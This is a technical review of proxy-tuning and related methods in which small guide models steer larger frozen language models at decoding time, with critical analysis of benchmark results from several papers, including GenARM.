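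The results for the directly tuned models show that this explanation is too broad. Code Llama improves from 68.9% at 7B to 78.6% at 13B, so a larger pre-trained model does help when it is trained on code directly. A large model may learn things from code that a small one can't, which an offset computed from the small pair would therefore lack. The 70B model may also have already learned much of what the guide learned, since it solved 62% of the problems unaided.

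*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* reports that when the pre-trained knowledge of the large and small models differs greatly, combining the large model with the tuned guide can work worse than using either alone. The paper adds a third, intermediate model while tuning the guide, which raised accuracy after transfer by up to 5% on tests of language modelling, topic classification and question answering.

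### Guides trained for a single task

For the third set of experiments, Liu and colleagues trained one guide on 87,622 trivia questions from TriviaQA and another on 7,473 GSM problems. For comparison, they trained the larger models on the same data by full tuning, which updates every weight, and by LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. LoRA needs fewer computing resources than full tuning but still requires access to the large model's weights.

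| | TriviaQA | GSM |
|---|---|---|
| 13B alone | 36.8 | 6.6 |
| 13B guided | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| 13B, LoRA | 66.0 | 32.4 |
| 13B, full tuning | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B alone | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| 70B guided | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B, LoRA | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B, full tuning | 63.1 | 67.9 |

The guides alone scored 54.7% on TriviaQA and 40.6% on GSM. On GSM, the guided 70B model beat its guide by 13 points, a much larger gain than in code, and closed 76% of the gap to full tuning, compared with 84% at 13B. On TriviaQA, the share of the gap closed rose from 84% at 13B to 98% at 70B, the only clear rise among the tests scored against an answer key. The paper also prints a second set of results for these experiments, with scores that differ by up to about two points. In that set, the TriviaQA shares are 81% and 94%, and the guided 13B model scores 54.7% on TriviaQA, the same as its guide.

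The share of the gap closed on TriviaQA rises with model size only when measured against full tuning, which was a weak baseline there. LoRA beat full tuning by 6.5 points at 13B and 12.2 at 70B. Measured against LoRA, guidance closed 65% of the gap at 13B and 58% at 70B, so the share falls with size here too. The 98% figure reflects full tuning's small gain at 70B more than the amount the guide passed on.

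Liu and colleagues suggest that LoRA did well on TriviaQA because the answers are short and resemble what the untuned model would have written, so little had to change. GSM solutions are long and have an unusual format, and LoRA did worse than guidance on them at 13B. Guidance also took much less time to prepare. On the same four processors, training the 7B guide on TriviaQA took about 30 hours, while applying LoRA to the 70B model took 459 hours. For GSM, training the guide took under 3 hours and applying LoRA took about 39.

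### Guidance against prompting

All these shares are measured from the large model's untuned score, which is very low in most of the tests. The first GSM problem asks how much Janet earns a day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Llama 2 13B answered "$16" with no working. With the chat guide, it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, $18. On other prompts, the untuned model repeated a single line until it reached the length limit. In these cases the model failed to produce a usable answer, and a few worked examples in the prompt can fix many such failures.

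In *Llama 2*, the report that introduced these models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) put eight worked examples before each GSM problem. The untuned 70B model then solved 56.8% of the problems instead of 9.6%. The table shows this score alongside the guided scores and includes results for the chat models reported in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Where the proxy-tuning paper gives two scores, the table includes both.

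| GSM, % solved | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no examples | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Untuned, eight examples (Touvron and colleagues) | 28.7 | 56.8 |
| Guided by the chat guide, no examples | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Guided by the GSM-trained guide, no examples | 41.8–43.9 | 53.9–54.4 |
| Llama 2 chat, no examples | 32.4 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 chat, eight examples (Ivison and colleagues) | 9.0 | 59.0 |

At 70B, prompting beat the chat guide by almost 25 points. It also did slightly better than the guide trained on GSM itself, although that difference is too small to be reliable on a test of 1,319 problems. At 13B, prompting and the chat guide scored about the same, and the GSM-trained guide was clearly better than both. The evaluations come from different groups with different prompts, so small differences mean little. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on another family of models, supports the 13B baseline.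 It tested untuned Llama 2 13B with examples and found 28.1%.

By this standard, the 53% share on GSM is misleading. With eight examples, the untuned 70B model beat the directly tuned chat model's zero-shot score of 51.8%, so the gap was mostly due to the untuned model not showing its working. The chat guide also got the model to show its working, but the guided model solved far fewer problems than the untuned model did with examples. Chat guidance at 70B therefore degrades performance compared with the large model at its best.

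Liu and colleagues left out examples because they found that Llama 2 chat often fails to follow the examples' format. It treats the prompt as a turn in a conversation and tends to respond to all the questions in it. The table is consistent with this for the smaller models, where examples cut the chat model's score from 32.4% to 9.0% at 13B and from 23.0% to 12.0% at 7B, the guide's size. But the 70B chat model improved with examples, so this reason doesn't justify testing the large model without them. In the guided runs, the chat guide already received a different prompt from the other two models, so the researchers could in principle have shown the examples only to the untuned models.

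TriviaQA has a similar problem. Touvron and colleagues report 73.1% and 82.4% for the untuned 13B and 70B models without any examples, against 36.8% and 45.2% in the proxy-tuning paper. The two papers used different subsets of the questions, but that alone seems unlikely to explain gaps of more than 35 points. The scoring rule probably matters more. Liu and colleagues counted an answer only if it exactly matched the reference or a listed alternative. They say they chose this rule because answering in the right style was part of the task. When asked who was behind The Chipmunks, for example, the untuned 13B model wrote "Ross Bagdasarian Sr.", while the guided one wrote "Ross Bagdasarian". The gain on TriviaQA therefore comes partly, and perhaps mostly, from giving answers in the expected format.

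Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether a guide adds anything beyond examples in the prompt. Hayase and colleagues got their 20-point gain on GSM8K with worked examples already in the prompt, and their unguided score for Llama 3.1 8B is close to the 56.5% in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. A guide can therefore add a great deal on top of prompting. But they gave no examples for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, where guidance raised the score from 27.8%, barely above guessing, to 59.5%. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports 66.9% for the same untuned model with examples.

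Prompting also competes with guidance on open-ended instructions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) gets untuned models to behave as assistants with a system prompt and as few as three fixed examples, and reports respectable results from Llama 2 70B with one example. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts can be surprisingly competitive with tuning, but object that long prompts slow generation and use up the model's limited context. Guidance also slows generation, and their paper does not directly compare the two methods on AlpacaFarm.

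### Which tokens the guide changed

To see what the chat guide contributed, Liu and colleagues measured how much guidance raised the probability of each token that the guided model chose:

increase = guided probability of the chosen token − its unguided probability

In the GSM answers, they compared tokens on the left and right sides of each intermediate equation. In "10 + 8 = 18", the left side sets out a step of reasoning, and the right side has only one correct value. The average increase was 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They conclude that guidance contributes more to formulating the reasoning than to stating facts.

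This fits the idea that the guide supplies the method and the large model supplies the knowledge, but part of the difference has a simpler explanation. After "10 + 8 =", the unguided model may already give "18" a probability near 1, which leaves little room for an increase. The first number of a new equation is much less predictable. The increase could therefore be smaller on the right side of an equation even if the guide had equal influence on both sides.

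If the guide decides which steps to take, the weak GSM scores make sense. A 7B model that often sets up the wrong calculation will lead a larger model to do the same, even if the larger model is better at arithmetic. On the problem about Janet's eggs, the guide trained on GSM got the 13B model to copy the exact format of the training data, but one step wrongly multiplied the four eggs used for baking by seven, and the final answer was 30. One example can't show whether the guide caused the mistake, but it shows that a model can copy the format of a solution and still get the answer wrong.

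On TruthfulQA, the tokens whose probability rose most were nearly all stylistic, typically appearing in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Across the test sets, guidance changed the top-ranked token most often near the start of an answer, but applying it only to the first few tokens did not work well because the untuned model soon went back to repeating itself.

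### Whether guidance preserves knowledge

Liu and colleagues also suggest that guidance may preserve knowledge from pre-training better than full tuning does, because guidance leaves the larger model's weights unchanged, while full tuning changes every weight and can overwrite what the model learned. Their main evidence is that the guided models were more truthful than the directly tuned ones on open-ended TruthfulQA. At 13B, 90.5% of the guided model's answers were truthful, compared with 87.3% for the directly tuned model. At 70B, the truthful shares were 92.3% and 85.8%, and the informative shares were 92.8% and 93.8%. The guided models were not more truthful merely because they declined to answer, since refusals would have lowered their informativeness much further.

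On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the directly tuned 70B model beat the guided one by 9.1 points. If guidance had preserved more factual knowledge, the guided model should have won there too, since picking the true statement from a list requires the same knowledge and leaves less room for style.

In the open-ended comparison, the directly tuned models unusually got worse with size. The 7B chat model scored 81.3%, the 13B 80.4% and the 70B 79.6%. The 7B chat model, which served as the guide, therefore already outscored the larger tuned models that the guided models had to beat. The guided 70B model scored 85.1%, 3.8 points more than the guide alone.

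The TruthfulQA result is also harder to interpret because the chat guide, unlike the untuned models, received a system prompt telling it to be honest, to explain when a question makes no sense and not to share false information. The offset therefore combined the effects of tuning and of those instructions, which the researchers say improve the chat models dramatically.

TriviaQA tests factual recall more directly, and its results support half of the argument. On the 70B model, LoRA scored 75.3% and full tuning scored 63.1%, which is consistent with full tuning having damaged the model's knowledge. But the guided 70B model scored only 62.7%, so leaving the large model's weights unchanged was not enough to keep its knowledge available. This may be because the offset came from a guide that had itself been fully tuned.

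### Large models that already answer in the right form

Proxy-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on 3,531 multiple-choice news questions from 54.2% to 56.5%, which is about 80 more correct answers. The questions dated from June 2022 to December 2023, after the September 2021 training cutoff that OpenAI gave for GPT-3.5. Format and a missing system prompt could explain little of the gain, because GPT-3.5 was already instruction-tuned and only had to choose a letter. Training had improved the guide by 8.8 points, so roughly a quarter of its improvement carried over to GPT-3.5.

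GPT-3.5 was already far more accurate than the guide, so the guide's own score isn't a general upper limit. But the conditions were favourable. To save computing time, Liu and colleagues retrained the guide on ten news articles retrieved for each test question, which is why they call it an oracle. A realistic update would use a broad collection of recent text. Nobody outside OpenAI could tune GPT-3.5 on the same articles in the same way, so we can't compare the result with a directly tuned GPT-3.5 to see how much of the possible gain the guide delivered.

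A later study, *ProxyThinker* (2025), found much fuller transfer in models that answer questions about images. A 7B guide trained to reason step by step raised a larger model without that training to 40.3% on MathVision and 57.2% on MathVerse, two sets of visual mathematics problems, matching a 32B model that had received the reasoning training directly. These scores used the best of 15 guidance weights, chosen by their results on the test itself, which makes guidance look somewhat better than it would on new problems. The main results were one to two points lower, at 39.2% and 55.1%, but that shortfall is far smaller than the 12.9 points that separated the guided and directly tuned 13B models on CodexEval.

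## When the guide is too small or too different: 1.1B and 7B guides on a 13B model

The guides in the proxy-tuning study all had 7 billion parameters, so its results can't show how small a guide can be before it does harm. In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 13B with guides of two sizes. The smaller was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and uses Llama 2's vocabulary, and the larger was Llama 2 7B.

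For four of the five tests, the researchers trained a guide of each size on that test's training data. TruthfulQA has no training data, so they used the chat versions of the two small models as guides. In CNN/DailyMail, the model summarizes news articles, and its summaries are scored by ROUGE-2, the overlap in two-word sequences with a reference summary. No prompt contained worked examples.

| | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CNN/DailyMail | MMLU | Average |
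|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B alone | 6.90 | 46.13 | 36.44 | 8.94 | 51.25 | 29.93 |
| 13B directly tuned | 47.23 | 61.93 | 56.36 | 15.50 | 57.94 | 47.79 |
| 1.1B guide alone | 12.51 | 29.01 | 33.66 | 14.22 | 37.26 | 25.33 |
| 13B, 1.1B guide, α = 1 | 16.91 | 31.48 | 48.74 | 13.23 | 39.88 | 30.05 |
| 13B, 1.1B guide, adaptive α | 18.27 | 37.05 | 53.81 | 14.48 | 48.32 | 34.39 |
| 7B guide alone | 37.07 | 60.02 | 52.10 | 15.21 | 56.23 | 44.13 |
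| 13B, 7B guide, α = 1 | 37.68 | 61.02 | 52.81 | 14.37 | 56.24 | 44.42 |
| 13B, 7B guide, adaptive α | 39.34 | 61.56 | 57.11 | 15.31 | 57.15 | 46.09 |

The averages here are calculated from the column scores. For the two rows with a 1.1B guide, the paper prints 31.74 and 34.86, which don't match the averages of its own scores. The first misprint matters because it would mean that fixed-weight guidance from the 1.1B model gained almost two points on average, when it gained about a tenth of a point.

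### Where the 1.1B guide did harm

The average stayed flat even though scores on individual benchmarks changed a lot. At α = 1, the 1.1B guide raised the 13B model's score by 10 points on GSM8K and 12 on TriviaQA, but lowered it by 11 on MMLU and almost 15 on TruthfulQA.

The gains came on tests where the untuned model often fails to answer in the expected form. Even a tiny guide can steer the larger model toward short answers, which score better on TriviaQA. The guided model also drew on the larger model's knowledge there, and it beat both the guide and the unguided model. It beat both on GSM8K too, but its score of 16.9% is well below the 28.7% that Touvron and colleagues got from the untuned 13B model with eight worked examples in the prompt.

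On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the 13B model was already far more accurate than the guide, and guidance brought its scores close to the guide's. It lost 11 points on MMLU, even though tuning had improved the guide by 12 points on the same benchmark. TinyLlama scored 25.0% before tuning, about what guessing among four options would give, and 37.3% after it.

The subtraction probably removed little, because an untuned guide at chance level has preferences that bear little relation to the right answer. The offset would then contain nearly all of the tuned guide's preferences among the options. The tuned guide was right 37% of the time, and the formula added its preferences to those of a model that was right 51% of the time.

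The 7B guide raised the untuned 13B model's scores on all five tests. This is weaker evidence for steering than it looks, because the guide alone also beat the untuned 13B model on all five. The guide's own performance limited the gains. At α = 1, the guided model never beat its guide by more than one point, and it did worse than the guide on summaries. On average, guidance closed 81% of the gap between the untuned 13B model and direct tuning, compared with 79% for the guide alone.

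The comparison also doesn't isolate size. TinyLlama is a separate model that another group pre-trained, not a smaller Llama 2, so some of the damage may come from differences in what the two models learned.

### Choosing the guidance weight at each token

Fan and colleagues blamed the fixed guidance weight and proposed setting α anew for every token, a method they call dynamic logit fusion. It rests on an assumption about distance. At each step, they assume, tuning would have moved the large model's probabilities as far as it moved the guide's. They measure how far by KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions, so they match it in both orders:

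mismatch = [KL(guided, large) − KL(tuned guide, untuned guide)]² + [KL(large, guided) − KL(untuned guide, tuned guide)]²

For each token, the program

1. runs the three models and computes the two divergences between the guides;
2. tries every α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and computes the mismatch for each;
3. keeps the α with the smallest mismatch and uses it to choose the token.

The trials add little time because they reuse logits the models have already produced. Using 7B guides, answering 1,000 test items took 166 seconds including the trials, compared with 158 at a fixed α and 60 for a directly tuned 13B model.

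The rule can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as it does in the opening section's example, where tuning made the guide more confident in a wrong answer. The large model gave the right answer a probability of 0.70 and the wrong one 0.20. Tuning moved the guide by a divergence of 0.20 in one order and 0.23 in the other. At α = 1 the right answer keeps its lead, but the large model moves by only 0.13 and 0.12, so the rule raises α to 1.3, where the match is closest. This is just past the flip point, and the wrong answer leads by 48.6% to 48.5%.

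The rule steers a more confident large model even more strongly. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 95% and the wrong one 2%, its probabilities are so hard to move that the search for α stops at the upper limit of 2. The wrong answer's probability then rises to 13%, compared with 5% at α = 1. The rule controls how far the large model moves, but the guide alone determines the direction.

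The rule nevertheless helped on every test. It cut the loss on MMLU from 11.4 points to 2.9 and on TruthfulQA from 14.7 to 9.1, but the 13B model still did better on both without a guide. The 7B guide caused no loss, and with it the adaptive weight added 1.7 points on average and 4.3 on TriviaQA. It also beat fixed weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

The paper reports that its method closes 96.4% of the gap to direct tuning with the 7B guide and 72.9% with the 1.1B guide. These figures are the guided model's average score divided by the directly tuned model's average score, and the untuned 13B model gets 63% on the same measure. Measured from the untuned model's score, the 7B guide closes 90% of the gap and the 1.1B guide closes 25%.

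Fan and colleagues also compared their adaptive method with prompting. With the 7B guide, which is about half the large model's size, the method beat a prompt containing five worked examples, both on MMLU and on the average of the other tests. Using the examples and the guide together improved MMLU scores further but made little difference on the other tests.

### Four guides at once

Each of these results used a guide trained for that test. In deployment, the type of question is often not known in advance, so Fan and colleagues also gave the 13B model four guides together, one each for GSM8K, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and CNN/DailyMail. At each token, the program searched for the best weight for each guide, then applied only the guide whose best weight gave the smallest mismatch, summed over all four guides. The researchers also tested the model on MMLU, which none of the guides had been trained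 for.

| | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CNN/DailyMail | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B alone | 6.89 | 46.13 | 36.5 | 8.94 | 51.25 |
| 13B, four 1.1B guides | 18.65 | 36.33 | 18.84 | 9.38 | 44.38 |
| 13B, four 7B guides | 34.87 | 42.25 | 22.48 | 10.52 | 51.31 |
| 7B tuned on mixed data, alone | 34.72 | 33.28 | 51.54 | 16.30 | 35.82 |
| 13B tuned on mixed data | 39.03 | 44.39 | 62.79 | 16.95 | 50.58 |

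The 13B model's TriviaQA score fell from 36.5% without guidance to 22.5% with the 7B guides and 18.8% with the 1.1B guides. One of the four 7B guides had been trained on TriviaQA and scored 52.1% alone. The other three scored 20.4%, 0.2% and 0.2%, presumably because they had learned to write worked solutions, conversational replies and summaries, while the test required a name. The mismatch compares distances and doesn't measure how well each guide suits the question, so an unsuitable guide can take over in the middle of an answer. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicts between tasks that they couldn't resolve without the guides' training data.

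TruthfulQA scores also fell at both guide sizes, so even with 7B guides the large model got worse on two of the four tasks that had a specialist guide. A single 7B model tuned on mixed data averaged 34.0% on those four tasks, compared with 27.5% for the guided 13B model. The guided model did better on MMLU, where it kept the 13B model's 51% while the 7B model scored 36%. With the four 1.1B guides, the large model's MMLU score dropped by 7 points.

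### When guidance is worse than either model

With one guide, the scores of Fan and colleagues never fell below both the large model's and the guide's, the outcome that *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* reports for badly matched pairs. It may seem odd that combining two models could produce an error that neither would make alone, but the subtraction makes it possible. Suppose a question has three possible answers:

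| | Right answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Untuned guide | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tuned guide | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Tuned ÷ untuned | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Guided model, α = 1 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The large model and the tuned guide both favour the right answer, yet the guided model chooses the wrong answer, A, with a probability of 64%. Tuning weakened the small model's strong preference for the right answer but did not reverse it. The same change reversed the large model's preference because that preference was only slight.

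One way to prevent such errors is to train the guide as part of the combination it will be used in. *Consistent Proxy Tuning* (CPT, 2024) points out that proxy-tuning trains the small model alone but then combines its output with that of two other models. CPT adds those two models, the frozen large model and the frozen untuned guide, to the training process and computes the loss from the combined output of all three.

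This changes what the guide has to learn. In ordinary training, the push on the guide's logit for the correct token is proportional to

1 − the guide's own probability for that token

In training on the combined output, it is proportional to

1 − the guided model's probability for that token

If the guide alone would give the correct token a probability of 0.30 but the guided model already gives it 0.95, the push shrinks from 0.70 to 0.05. Most of the guide's training therefore goes to the large model's mistakes. On MMLU, for example, this training would do less to make a 1.1B guide favor particular answers on questions that the 13B model gets right. The approach requires the large model's logits for every training example. *CPT* also presents it as suitable for classifying images, since it works on logits alone.

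*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* addresses a setting where that requirement can't be met. A user's device holds private data, can tune only a small model, and can't query the large model until the system is in use. An intermediate model therefore takes the large model's place while the guide is being trained. This raised accuracy by up to 5% and lowered perplexity by up to 6 points. Both figures are best cases measured against ordinary proxy-tuning, so the guided model may still sometimes do worse than the large model alone.

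### A 1B guide from another family

Different pre-training doesn't always do harm. Hayase and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1B OLMo 2 guides, which came from a different developer. The size ratio was 8 to 1, not far from the 12 to 1 between Llama 2 13B and TinyLlama.

To make the models' predictions comparable, the method converts them from tokens to bytes. For each model, it finds every valid token sequence that covers the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. It then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with the same byte. This gives a probability for each of the 256 possible next bytes and for stopping. The conversion preserves each model's predictions almost exactly, so any loss of quality should come from the steering.

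The guided model beat both the large model and the guide on GSM8K and MMLU. The guide alone scored 35.2% on MMLU, but its guidance raised the large model's score by more than 30 points. The tuned TinyLlama scored about the same as this guide, but guidance from TinyLlama lowered the 13B model's score by 11 points. Neither size nor the guide's own accuracy can explain this difference.

The more likely reason is what each guide had been tuned to do. Fan and colleagues trained TinyLlama on MMLU's questions, so its offset mostly favoured particular answers. OLMo 2 1B Instruct is a general assistant, and Hayase and colleagues prompted the models to reason before choosing. Its offset could therefore encourage the large model to work through the question, leaving the facts to the large model. (The ThinkLogit experiments rely on the same division of labour, with 1.5B and 7B guides passing long reasoning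 to a 32B model.)

The baselines differ too. Llama 2 13B already chose answers competently, whereas Llama 3.1 8B scored barely above chance without worked examples. Even this successful guide improved Llama 3.1 8B's score less than worked examples do.

### Guide and base sizes in newer models

*CoSteer* makes a wider comparison, across five pairs of Qwen and Llama models. All of them are already instruction-tuned, which removes much of the formatting problem that inflates gains over untuned models. The offset, however, is the difference between a small model's logits with and without private material, such as the user's profile and past writing. The small model runs on the user's device, and the large model is never given the material. The large model with the private material in its prompt replaces the directly tuned model as the point of comparison.

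The scores below are GPT-4o's ratings of overall quality on Cogenesis, a set of everyday writing tasks such as drafting emails. The last column is for a different task, in which the model follows a stated preference for creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. It gives the share of the gap closed, averaged over the four preferences.

| Guide → large model | Guide with context | Large model alone | Guided | Large model with context | Share closed, writing | Share closed, preferences |
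|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 7B | 7.81 | 8.00 | 8.44 | 8.62 | 71% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 32B | 8.62 | 8.12 | 8.78 | 8.83 | 93% | 87% |
| Llama 1B → 8B | 7.69 | 7.69 | 7.29 | 8.61 | −43% | 107% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 8B | 7.85 | 8.27 | 8.62 | 8.96 | 51% | 2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 32B | 7.85 | 8.31 | 8.52 | 9.09 | 27% | −1% |

The two Qwen3 rows best isolate the effect of size because they use the same guide. On the writing tasks, the share of the gap closed fell from 51% to 27% when the large model's size increased from 8B to 32B. The 7B guide did best among the Qwen models, but with the private context it was better than the 32B model without that context. On the preference tasks, the 7B guide scored 0.827 alone and the guided 32B model scored 0.824, so adding the larger model did not improve the score.

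The 0.6B guide had almost no effect on the preference tasks. *CoSteer* suggests that the method's regulariser, a penalty on straying from the large model, limits the steering when the two models differ greatly in size. The equations make this unlikely, because with the published default settings, the method's 20 update steps reduce to the ordinary steering formula with α at about 1.8, whichever models are used. The offset may simply have been weak. Adding the preferences to the prompt raised the 0.6B model's own score by only 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the 1B Llama model.

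With the Llama pair, guidance did worse than either model alone on the writing tasks, scoring 7.29 for overall quality when the guide and the large model each scored 7.69. Personalisation rose from the large model's 7.13 to 7.73, so the guide passed on the wanted behaviour but lowered quality. *CoSteer* attributes the loss to the 1B model's tendency to write briefly. On the preference tasks, where brevity does less harm, the same pair slightly outperformed the large model with full context. Five human raters found a similar trade-off in a small test on 10 product reviews. Guidance raised personalisation from the large model's 3.40 out of 5 to 3.80, but lowered overall quality from 4.15 to 3.90.

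A guide from outside the larger model's family can be the better choice. When a 1.5B Qwen guide replaced the 1B Llama guide, using byte-level predictions, the 8B Llama model did better on abstracts and reviews but worse on longer posts. The Qwen guide is 50% larger, so this swap doesn't isolate the effect of family either.

*CoSteer* also ran ordinary proxy-tuning on the same five pairs, after tuning each guide on 1,000 examples per task. The table shows the change from the large model alone in ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with a reference text.

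| Guide → large model | Abstracts | Product reviews | Longer posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 7B | +0.95 | −0.61 | −0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 32B | +3.95 | −0.18 | −0.07 |
| Llama 1B → 8B | +0.22 | −4.08 | −0.93 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 8B | −0.16 | +0.08 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3 0.6B → 32B | +0.12 | −0.03 | −2.93 |

Most of these changes are too small to mean much, and word overlap is a crude measure of writing. But the three changes larger than one point fit the pattern in the Llama 2 results. Two were losses with guides of 1 billion parameters or fewer. The third was a gain with the 7B guide, which scored 43.6 on abstracts by itself, a point below the 44.6 of the 32B model it was steering.

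## GenARM: a 7B reward model guiding models up to 70B

A single small model can also steer a larger one, whereas proxy-tuning and its variants use the difference between two small models. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score text by human preference, then multiplied its token probabilities directly into those of frozen models with up to 70 billion parameters.

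### Why scores for whole answers fail halfway through

A conventional reward model reads a complete answer and returns one number. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ, the logistic function, turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

A decoder needs a score after every token, but this loss constrains only the scores of finished answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained this way can give an unfinished answer any score. In their example, the score stays at zero until the final token, when the model assigns the whole reward. Such a model can fit the preference data perfectly and still give a decoder no guidance before the last token.

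ARGS, an earlier method, uses a reward model meant for whole answers to score partial ones. It appends each of the ten or so most likely next tokens to the text, scores the results and adds the weighted scores to the large model's log-probabilities. When Xu and colleagues ran ARGS on open-ended instructions at its usual weight of 1.5, it produced gibberish, and they had to lower the weight to 0.4. Another method, Transfer-Q, first extends each candidate by 20 tokens to give the reward model more text to score. With two 7B models, it took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with about 7 seconds for GenARM.

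Rashid and colleagues instead trained the reward model on unfinished answers as well as full ones, labelling each fragment by whether its full answer was preferred or rejected. On summaries written by GPT-2 Large, this raised the average reward from ARGS's 1.57 to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a directly tuned model. When the reward model was about 20 times smaller than the Llama 2 7B model it steered, the average reward rose only from −0.97 to −0.88, within the margin of error, and GPT-4 preferred a directly tuned model's answers in 59% of comparisons.

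### A reward made of token probabilities

GenARM's guide is an autoregressive reward model, which has the architecture of an ordinary language model. The reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the guide gives it, and that log is a sum over tokens:

reward of answer = sum of log(guide's probability of each token, given the text before it)

Training uses the same preference pairs and nearly the same loss as before:

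loss = −log σ(β_r × [log-probability of preferred answer − log-probability of rejected answer])

Here β_r is a scaling factor fixed during training. At each step of generation, the decoder applies the rule

guided probability ∝ large model's probability × (guide's probability)^(1/β)

The exponent 1/β is the guidance weight α. The guide scores the entire vocabulary in a single pass, so each token takes two forward passes instead of the three that the steering formula requires.

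Expressing the reward as probabilities keeps it from being concentrated on the last token. Suppose there are four possible answers, two beginning with token A and two with token B. Exponentiating their rewards gives 6 and 2 for the A answers and 1 for each B answer. Dividing by the total of 10 gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Token A then has a probability of 0.8, the sum for its two answers, so the first token's probability already reflects the answers it can lead to.

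### What the expressiveness theorem covers

Xu and colleagues proved that an autoregressive reward model can guide the large model to any distribution over answers that a conventional reward model could. For any reward function, raising e to the power of each answer's reward and dividing by the total over all answers gives a probability distribution. The log probabilities equal the original rewards minus a constant for each prompt (2.30 in the example). Subtracting this constant changes neither the ranking of answers to a prompt nor the closed-form solution described under emulated fine-tuning.

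The theorem shows that a suitable distribution exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a 7B model will learn it from a limited set of preference pairs. For example, a reward that always favours the correct proof can be expressed as token probabilities, but a small model can't compute those probabilities if it can't tell a correct proof from a flawed one.

The theorem also concerns whole answers, while the decoder rescales after every token. Suppose the large model in the example chooses A and B equally often, always writes the second answer after A and splits evenly between the two after B. Multiplying the probabilities of whole answers at α = 1 gives A a probability of 0.67. The token-by-token rule gives it 0.80, because the guide prefers A mostly on account of an answer that the large model would never write. Even with a perfectly trained reward model, the decoder would therefore not sample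 from the intended distribution, for the same reason as in emulated fine-tuning.

### One guide, with nothing subtracted

The decoding rule lacks the steering formula's division by the untuned guide's probabilities. In the 70B experiments, Xu and colleagues started the reward model from Tulu 2 7B, a model that had already learned to follow instructions by imitation, and updated all its weights on preference data. An untuned guide therefore existed, and GenARM's rule can be rewritten around it:

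guided logit = large model's logit + α × offset + α × untuned guide's log-probability

The last term includes all the preferences the small model had before it was trained on preference data. If that training changes nothing, the offset is zero and the steering formula leaves the large model unchanged. GenARM's rule still multiplies in the small model's probabilities, including any leaning towards a wrong answer, as in the opening section's example. If the two models are identical, the rule at α = 1 squares their probabilities, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

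GenARM's training loss has no built-in way to remove this term. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the tuning method in the comparisons below, measures each answer's log-probability relative to the untuned model's, so every answer starts with a reward of zero. GenARM's loss uses the raw log-probability, to which each extra token adds a negative number. A long answer therefore starts with a lower reward than a short one, and training has to overcome that difference when the judge preferred the long answer.

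GenARM uses no reference model, which in practice saves one pass through a small model per token. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets the reward model guide any large model, but proxy-tuning showed that an offset can also be applied to different large models. The GenARM experiments do not include a version that subtracts the untuned guide. The nearest evidence is Dou and colleagues' translation study, in which only the difference between two models gave a clear gain. However, that study adapted models to new subject matter, and preference training may behave differently.

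### The Tulu 2 scaling test

In a preliminary test with a 7B guide and a 7B base model, GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data. GenARM won 48.0% of comparisons with a DPO-tuned model, tied 6.9% and lost 45.1%, too small a difference to separate the two on 300 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, ARGS scored 26.9% against the same DPO model and Transfer-Q scored 33.7%.

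The larger test kept the 7B guide and increased the size of the frozen model. The Tulu 2 family has instruction-tuned models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and a DPO-tuned version of each. The models without DPO already answer in the expected form, so they are a fairer baseline than the one in the proxy-tuning tests. Xu and colleagues scored the models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, using two reference models. The scores are raw win rates and length-controlled ones, which correct for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

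| Frozen model | Tulu 2 7B as reference | GPT-4 as reference | GenARM against DPO directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GenARM above DPO | About equal | GenARM ahead |
| 13B | GenARM just below DPO | About equal | GenARM ahead |
| 70B | Over 70% of the gap closed | Over 60% closed (length-controlled), 50% (raw) | DPO slightly ahead |

The guide could replace direct tuning for models of its own size and nearly twice its size, but not for models ten times its size. Proxy-tuning showed a similar decline on most tests with an answer key. The 70% figure also depends on which model the guided answers are compared with. Against GPT-4, a much stronger opponent than Tulu 2 7B, the same answers closed only half the gap in raw win rate.

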